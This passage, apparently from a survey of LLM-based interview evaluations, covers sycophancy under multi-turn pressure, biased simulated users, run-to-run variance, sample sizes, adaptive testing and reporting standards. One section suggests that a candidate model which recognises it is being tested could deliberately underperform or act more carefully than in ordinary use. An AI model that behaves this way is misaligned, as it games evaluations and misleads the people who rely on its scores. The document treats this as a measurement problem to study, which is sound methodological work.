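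A question that introduces a wrong alternative may do even more harm. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks, spreading the possible answers over several turns. This reduced the models' ability to stick to a correct answer, or to keep declining to answer, when they met incorrect suggestions, by up to 30% on average and by 65% for some models. Models that had first declined to answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at almost the same rates, up to 50%. If a candidate accepts whatever the examiner suggests, its score depends mostly on those suggestions.

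It is better to score a candidate's knowledge separately from how it responds to pressure. A doctor who consults a model needs it to hold firm when it is right, so a candidate that drops a correct answer under mild pressure arguably doesn't really know it. But it may also give way because its training rewarded agreeing with users, and more medical knowledge wouldn't fix that. The examiner could first ask neutral questions that test knowledge, then challenge a fixed share of right and wrong answers in the same words. The report would give the share of right answers abandoned next to the share of wrong ones corrected, as Lee recommends.

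### Evidence from simulated users

More evidence comes from tests in which a language model plays a customer and the candidate has to complete a task, such as handling a return. These tests measure different skills from a knowledge interview, but both use a model to write the other side of the conversation.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the candidate and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate differed by almost 9 points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. KIEval's prompt would probably bias an examiner the other way, towards too much doubt. An examiner's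 manner can therefore change the result of an interview and needs to be checked separately.

The candidate's score does not reliably show whether the examiner followed its instructions. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user violated its own instructions in nearly a quarter of the successful runs.

Existing quality checks can miss favouritism too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one selected candidate. This shifted the candidates' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of checks detected it. An examiner could have the same effect by giving one candidate clearer hints or gentler questions. To look for this, testers could remove the candidates' names from a sample of transcripts and have people rate how much help each examiner turn gives. They could then check whether one candidate gets more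 help than the others after equally bad answers.

### Whether the candidate recognises the test

The examiner's style may also reveal that the conversation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked them to tell which was which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The experiment measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their answers as a result. A knowledge interview is probably easy to recognise, since few ordinary users ask one probing question after another about why summers are warm. A candidate that recognised the test could deliberately answer badly, making its score too low, or take more care than usual and seem more reliable than it is in ordinary use. But recognising the test wouldn't give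 the candidate facts it doesn't know, so this is a smaller threat to a high knowledge score than a leaked answer or a generous hint.

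## Whether a repeat would agree and whether models can be compared

To compare models, testers need to know how much scores vary between repeat interviews and whether the models faced equally hard questions. A three-point lead means little if a second interview could change either model's score by five points.

### What can change between two interviews

Two interviews of the same model can differ in four ways. They may start from different seed questions, the examiner may word its questions differently, the candidate may answer the same question differently, and the judge may rate the same answer differently. Repeating only part of the interview helps to separate these sources:

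1. The judge rates the same finished transcripts again. Any change comes from the judge.
2. The candidate answers the same opening question several times. Variation beyond the judge's own comes from the candidate.
3. The examiner and candidate repeat the whole session from the same seed question. This adds the variation in the examiner's wording.
4. The tester compares sessions from different seed questions, which adds differences between the questions.

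If the sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Suppose scores from repeated sessions with one seed question have a variance of 225, and repeated ratings of one transcript have a variance of 75. The conversation then accounts for the other 150. Dividing that 150 between examiner and candidate is harder, because after the first round each reacts to the other.

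Estimates of run-to-run variation need more than a few repeats. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of models that use software tools and images, compared three full reruns with three new ratings of fixed transcripts. In the full reruns, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When only the judge's ratings were repeated, it was 0.95 and 0.79. For Kimi, the judge alone seems to vary more than the whole process, which should not happen because full reruns include the judge's variation. Three runs are too few, since the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from them extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

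Other measurements suggest that the answers usually vary more than the ratings. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), sampling new answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeating the judging. This test uses several judges, which reduces the variation from judging, so the ratio may be lower with a single judge.

The closest evidence on examiners comes from *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), in which one model draws out another's opinions in free conversation. Two runs with the same questioning model led to the same verdict in 79.1% of cases. With different questioning models, the figure was about 73%, so most of the disagreement occurred even when the questioner stayed the same. But percentage agreement doesn't separate random differences from an examiner's systematic errors, and only the random differences largely cancel out over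 hundreds of sessions.

Average scores can be stable even when the results of single sessions are not. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models imitate particular users, ran the same tasks three times. A model's pass rate differed between two runs by 1.1 to 2.3 points on average and by 4.7 at most, but on individual chat tasks the kappa for agreement between runs was only about 0.46. An interview can therefore give a usable average score even if repeating it would often change the finding about a particular gap in the model's knowledge.

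### Identical reruns and deliberately different ones

Yu and colleagues write that KIEval's fixed seed and switched-off sampling guarantee identical responses in every run.

Commercial providers don't promise that a repeated run will give the same output. OpenAI describes output with a fixed seed only as "(mostly) consistent", according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that Google calls its models' output mostly deterministic and that Anthropic recommends sampling several times to check consistency. These statements apply even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable next token. Some models don't let users choose the temperature. GPT-5 is one, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

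Rounding is one reason a model can give different output for the same input. Hardware can produce slightly different intermediate values, which can change the token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) also lists batching, in which a provider processes several requests together, and unannounced updates to the model or its software. Running an open model locally avoids those updates, but identical settings still don't always give identical output.

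Small differences have larger effects in an interview than in a single answer. If the candidate's first reply mentions daylight in one run and the angle of sunlight in another, the examiner may ask about different things in round 2, and the sessions may differ more in later rounds. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that models remained quite unreliable over several turns even at temperature 0. Such divergence could explain part of the 3.5-point difference between the two KIEval scores for Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B.

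A repeatable score can still be misleading. Suppose a model scores 74 with one random seed and 78 with another. Anyone who reruns the first seed will get 74 every time and may conclude that the score is exact, although it is only one of many the model could have received. Fixing the seed is useful for checking someone else's calculation, but it hides the variation that matters for comparing models.

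In TreeEval, Li and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 1 so that it asks different questions each time, which makes the test hard to leak. They average three runs and report the variance, which is small in most comparisons. An exception is Yi 34B against Xwin 13B, where Yi won by an average of 3.12 points to 1.88 with a variance of 0.40, or a standard deviation of 0.63. A tie would be 2.5 each, so Yi's average is only about one standard deviation above a tie. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run would put Xwin ahead about one time in six.

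Several varied runs are better for comparing models than one run that can be repeated exactly. Publishing the transcripts would still let others check the ratings without reproducing the conversations.

### Five runs of the same interview

Kim and colleagues measured the variation directly by running LLM-as-an-Interviewer five times in each of several setups. GPT-4o was the examiner, at temperature 0 or 1, and the candidates were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, always at temperature 1. The table shows the standard deviation across runs, in percentage points, after each attempt at the seed question:

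| Questions | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthQA | 2.44 | 1.51 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| MATH, all | 3.58 | 4.80 | 5.83 | 6.42 | 7.04 |
| MATH, easy | 11.15 | 11.27 | 8.39 | 7.97 | 8.90 |
| MATH, hard | 5.31 | 10.32 | 12.81 | 13.72 | 13.32 |

Further attempts made scores more stable on the DepthQA science questions but roughly doubled the variation on MATH. According to Kim and colleagues, the variation grew because candidates solve few hard problems at first and then occasionally get one right thanks to feedback.

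That explanation fits the arithmetic of pass-or-fail scores, which vary most when the chance of success is near 50% and least when it is near 0 or 100%. Feedback raises scores on hard problems from near 0 towards 50%, and DepthQA scores from about 90% towards 100%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the framework is robust in most cases, because the variation stays stable once the hard problems are excluded. But their hard category covers three of MATH's five difficulty levels, and a tester who wants to compare strong models can't leave those problems out.

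A smaller standard deviation is also of little use if the gaps between models shrink even faster. The next table takes the three candidates from the five-run test and sets the gap between the best and worst of them, from the main experiment, beside the variation across runs:

| Questions and attempt | Gap (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Gap divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
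| MATH, 1st | 17.2 | 3.58 | 4.8 |
| MATH, 3rd | 25.2 | 5.83 | 4.3 |
| DepthQA, 1st | 5.3 | 2.44 | 2.2 |
| DepthQA, 3rd | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.0 |

The last figure should be at least 2.8 for two single runs to differ clearly at the 95% level. MATH meets this standard for the best and worst of the three candidates, but DepthQA does not. By the third attempt, almost every candidate scores close to full marks on DepthQA, which makes it more repeatable but less useful for telling models apart.

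These ratios are probably too low for a full-sized test. If chance affects each problem separately, the standard deviation of a score on n problems can't exceed 50/√n points. The MATH runs have a standard deviation of 7.04, so each probably had about 50 problems or fewer, while the gaps were measured on 500. On 500 problems, the standard deviation would be less than a third as large. More questions would raise all the ratios, but DepthQA would still separate the candidates less well after feedback.

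The five runs also don't show where the variation comes from. The candidates' temperature was always 1, and the published figures combine both examiner temperatures. Separate figures for each examiner temperature would show how much of the variation disappears when the examiner's sampling is switched off.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

Kim and colleagues also checked whether fewer than 500 questions would be enough. They drew random samples of 100, 300 and 500 from their 500 results, 10,000 times each, and found no significant difference from the full set (p-values of 0.809, 0.832 and 0.766). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.

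These high p-values don't prove that 100 questions are enough. The samples came from the same 500 results, so on average they had to match the full set, as would samples of ten. Sample size affects how far a single sample is likely to be from the average. For GPT-4o's 44.4% on the first attempt at MATH, the standard error is 5.0 points with 100 problems and 2.2 with 500. Among the six candidates, three of the five gaps between neighbours in the ranking were smaller than 5 points.

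For KIEval, the same calculation needs an assumption about how much scores vary from session to session. A standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale is a reasonable guess. The standard error of an average over 200 sessions is then

25 / √200 = 1.8 points.

If two models are tested independently, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times the standard error of a single score, or 2.5 points. Their scores must differ by at least 1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level.

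Many of KIEval's gaps between small models are smaller than 4.9 points. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B scored 78.5, Yi 6B 76.8 and Llama 2 7B 74.4, so no two of these are clearly different. Of the 15 comparisons among these three models across all five benchmarks, only three show gaps clearly larger than 4.9 points. Llama leads both other models on HellaSwag, and Yi leads one of the others on C-Eval. MPT 7B is easier to rank because it trails each of the three by more than 4.9 points on every benchmark, except on C-Eval, where it trails Llama by 4.4.

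Averaging over the five benchmarks gives 1,000 sessions per model and lowers the threshold to 2.2 points. Yi (74.3), Mistral (73.0) and Llama (72.4) are still too close to separate. All three are at least 10 points ahead of MPT.

Using the same seed questions for every candidate makes comparisons more precise. If a question about enzymes is hard for both models, it lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites Miller's (2024) advice to compare models question by question. With 200 sessions, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' session scores lowers the threshold from 4.9 to 3.5 points, while a correlation of 0.2 lowers it only to 4.4.

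The lower correlation may be more realistic for conversations. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, found that a substantial part of the variation between scenarios was specific to one model, so a scenario that was hard for one wasn't necessarily hard for another. Yu and colleagues used a fixed seed to choose the questions, so they could calculate the real correlation from their existing sessions.

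Miller also recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between related results. For an interview, this means treating the session, not the round, as the unit.

Testers can also plan how to spend extra effort. Generalizability theory, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies to ratings by language models, uses the variance from each source to predict how precise other designs would be. Suppose the variance of 625 (25 squared) in the KIEval example consists of 400 from the seed questions, 150 from the conversation and 75 from the judge. The standard error for one model would then be:

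| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 200 seed questions, one session each | 1.77 |
| The same, with three ratings of every session | 1.70 |
| 200 seed questions, two sessions each | 1.60 |
| 400 seed questions, one session each | 1.25 |

With these numbers, adding new seed questions is by far the best use of extra testing. But if the tester cared only about the original 200 questions, repeats would be the only way to reduce the error.

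The same theory gives a measure of how well a test ranks candidates:

reliability = (variance of the candidates' true scores) / (that variance + error variance that affects their order)

With 200 independent sessions per model, the error variance in the example is about 3.1. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability is 0.89. If the standard deviation is only about 1 point, reliability is 0.24 and the ranking is mostly noise. An interview that is good enough to compare a small model with a large one may therefore be unable to rank models of similar ability.

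*How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that agreement between runs with one model and one prompt supports conclusions only about that model and prompt. Repeating KIEval a hundred times with GPT-4 Turbo would give a precise estimate of how GPT-4 Turbo rates a candidate, but wouldn't show whether another examiner and judge would agree.

### When candidates get different questions

Candidates answer different follow-up questions, and running more sessions doesn't solve this problem. For example, candidate A might explain the seasons well and then get hard questions about polar climates, while candidate B struggles and gets easy ones about day length. B could then score higher because its questions were easier.

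Replaying one candidate's follow-up questions to another doesn't work well. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed turn such as "that one" can become incoherent when a model asks something that wasn't in the original conversation. Similarly, a follow-up that quotes one candidate's mistake would make no sense when put to a candidate that hadn't made it.

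School and admissions tests that adapt to the test-taker handle different questions with item response theory. It places the difficulty of a question and the ability of a test-taker on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

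Let a be 1 for every question. Candidate A gets questions of difficulty 2 and answers 50% correctly, so its estimated ability is 2. Candidate B gets questions of difficulty 0 and answers 73% correctly, so its estimated ability is 1. B has the higher percentage, but A is the stronger candidate. A would be expected to score 88% on B's questions, and B only 27% on A's.

This works only if the tester knows the difficulties beforehand. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated them from 102 models' earlier answers to six benchmarks. Their program then tests a new model by choosing, at each step, the question that gives the most information about its ability. The information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. This favours questions with high discrimination and a difficulty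 close to the model's estimated ability, so a right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

They tried this on six models at many points during training. To measure validity, they used the result on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests the same ability. To measure noise, they calculated how much the score jumped about from one training checkpoint to the next. Lower figures are better in both cases:

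| Questions | Rank error, random questions | Rank error, adaptive | Noise, random questions | Noise, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

With 50 questions, the adaptive test was slightly more valid and clearly less noisy than a random set of 500. When Hofmann and colleagues scored 100 random questions with item response theory, the rank error fell from 16.9 to 10.6, but the noise fell only from 19.8 to 17.8, so most of the reduction in noise came from choosing the questions adaptively.

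The method also avoids faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination because strong models get them "wrong" as often as weak ones. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while the adaptive set contained 0.01. The program can stop once the ability estimate is precise enough. One model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway, so a fixed number would have been too many at one stage or too few at the other.

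These results strongly support adaptive testing with a fixed question bank, but they apply only partly to interviews. A follow-up question written on the spot has no calibrated difficulty because no other model has answered it, and difficulty labels like JudgeAgent's don't provide that calibration. The standard formula also assumes that, for a given ability, answers are independent of one another, but in an interview a misunderstanding in round 2 can distort the answers in rounds 3 to 5.

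Very strong candidates are a problem even for a calibrated bank. If none of the earlier models solved a question, the data can't show how hard it is, and all such questions get the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with results from newer models.

The tester could still choose an interview's seed questions from a calibrated bank and give every candidate the same few scored questions before the follow-ups begin. The ability estimates from those questions would be comparable across candidates, and the follow-ups would help explain them. More ambitiously, the tester could collect follow-up questions from many interviews, rewrite them so that they make sense alone, and put them to a panel of models to measure their difficulty. But the follow-ups that depend most on a candidate's particular mistake would be the hardest to rewrite.

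### What the interviews cost

Yu and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 Turbo as examiner and judge costs about $27 per model per benchmark, for 200 sessions of five rounds each. Testing a candidate on all five benchmarks therefore costs about $135, plus the cost of running the candidate. Running the candidate on one benchmark took 0.74 GPU hours for Llama 2 7B and 9.38 GPU hours for Llama 2 70B.

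KIEval's cost rises in proportion to the number of models, because each model has its own interviews. Comparing every pair of models costs about $16 per pair by the same estimate, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. For ten models, KIEval costs $279 and comparing all 45 pairs costs $720. For a hundred models, the costs are $2,796 and $79,200. Pairwise tests can avoid this growth by comparing every model with a single reference model, as TreeEval does, but TreeEval's ranking depended heavily on the choice of reference.

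Kim and colleagues give a different figure for KIEval, $0.135 "per evaluation round", next to $0.072 for their own method. The $0.135 equals $27 divided by 200, so it is the cost of a whole session, and a single KIEval round costs about $0.027. The comparison may still be fair if the $0.072 also covers a whole session, but a reader who takes the label literally would overestimate KIEval's cost per round by a factor of five.

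The judge uses about three quarters of the tokens in KIEval because it rereads the conversation and comments on several aspects in every round. Rating every session three times would therefore take about two and a half times as many tokens in total, and in the earlier example it would reduce the standard error only from 1.77 to 1.70 points. Doubling the number of seed questions would take fewer tokens than that and reduce the standard error to 1.25.

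The number of available questions also limits how small a difference can be detected. Telling apart two independently tested models that differ by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 25, would take about 4,800 sessions per model. Many laboratories could afford the cost of roughly $650 per model, but ARC-Challenge has only about 1,170 test questions from which to start sessions.

### What testers should report

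Xuan and colleagues propose reporting standards for interactive tests in general. Testers should describe the whole system under test and the rules of the interaction: how a session starts, what the candidate can see and do, how the other side behaves, when the session stops, what is random, and what carries over between sessions. If these rules differ even slightly, two groups can end up running different tests under the same benchmark name.

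A repeatable account of a knowledge interview would include the exact versions of the examiner and judge, the date of the test, the prompts, the sampling settings, the seed questions and the maximum number of rounds. Yu and colleagues publish most of this, but they do not specify how to score the remaining rounds when a session stops early. That rule alone can change a session's score by 25 points.

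Xuan and colleagues also ask for the variance across random seeds and simulated users, and for evidence that the conclusions hold with other judges and counterparts. In KIEval, Yu and colleagues tried a second judge on only three candidates, did not try a second examiner, and reported their main results without standard errors. A small additional test would be to interview two closely matched candidates again with another examiner and new seed questions, since close rankings are the most likely to change.

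Another recommendation is to report the final outcome separately from the process, so that one score doesn't hide different strengths. KIEval already does this to some extent by scoring accuracy and conciseness separately. Evaluators could also report opening-round results separately, because these are the most comparable between candidates.

Xuan and colleagues warn against settling on one protocol too early, because that could narrow what counts as competence. They would rather standardise how testers describe and report their tests. A useful report comparing two models would give the average difference in their scores on shared seed questions, its standard error, the number of sessions, and the same difference measured again with a second examiner and judge.
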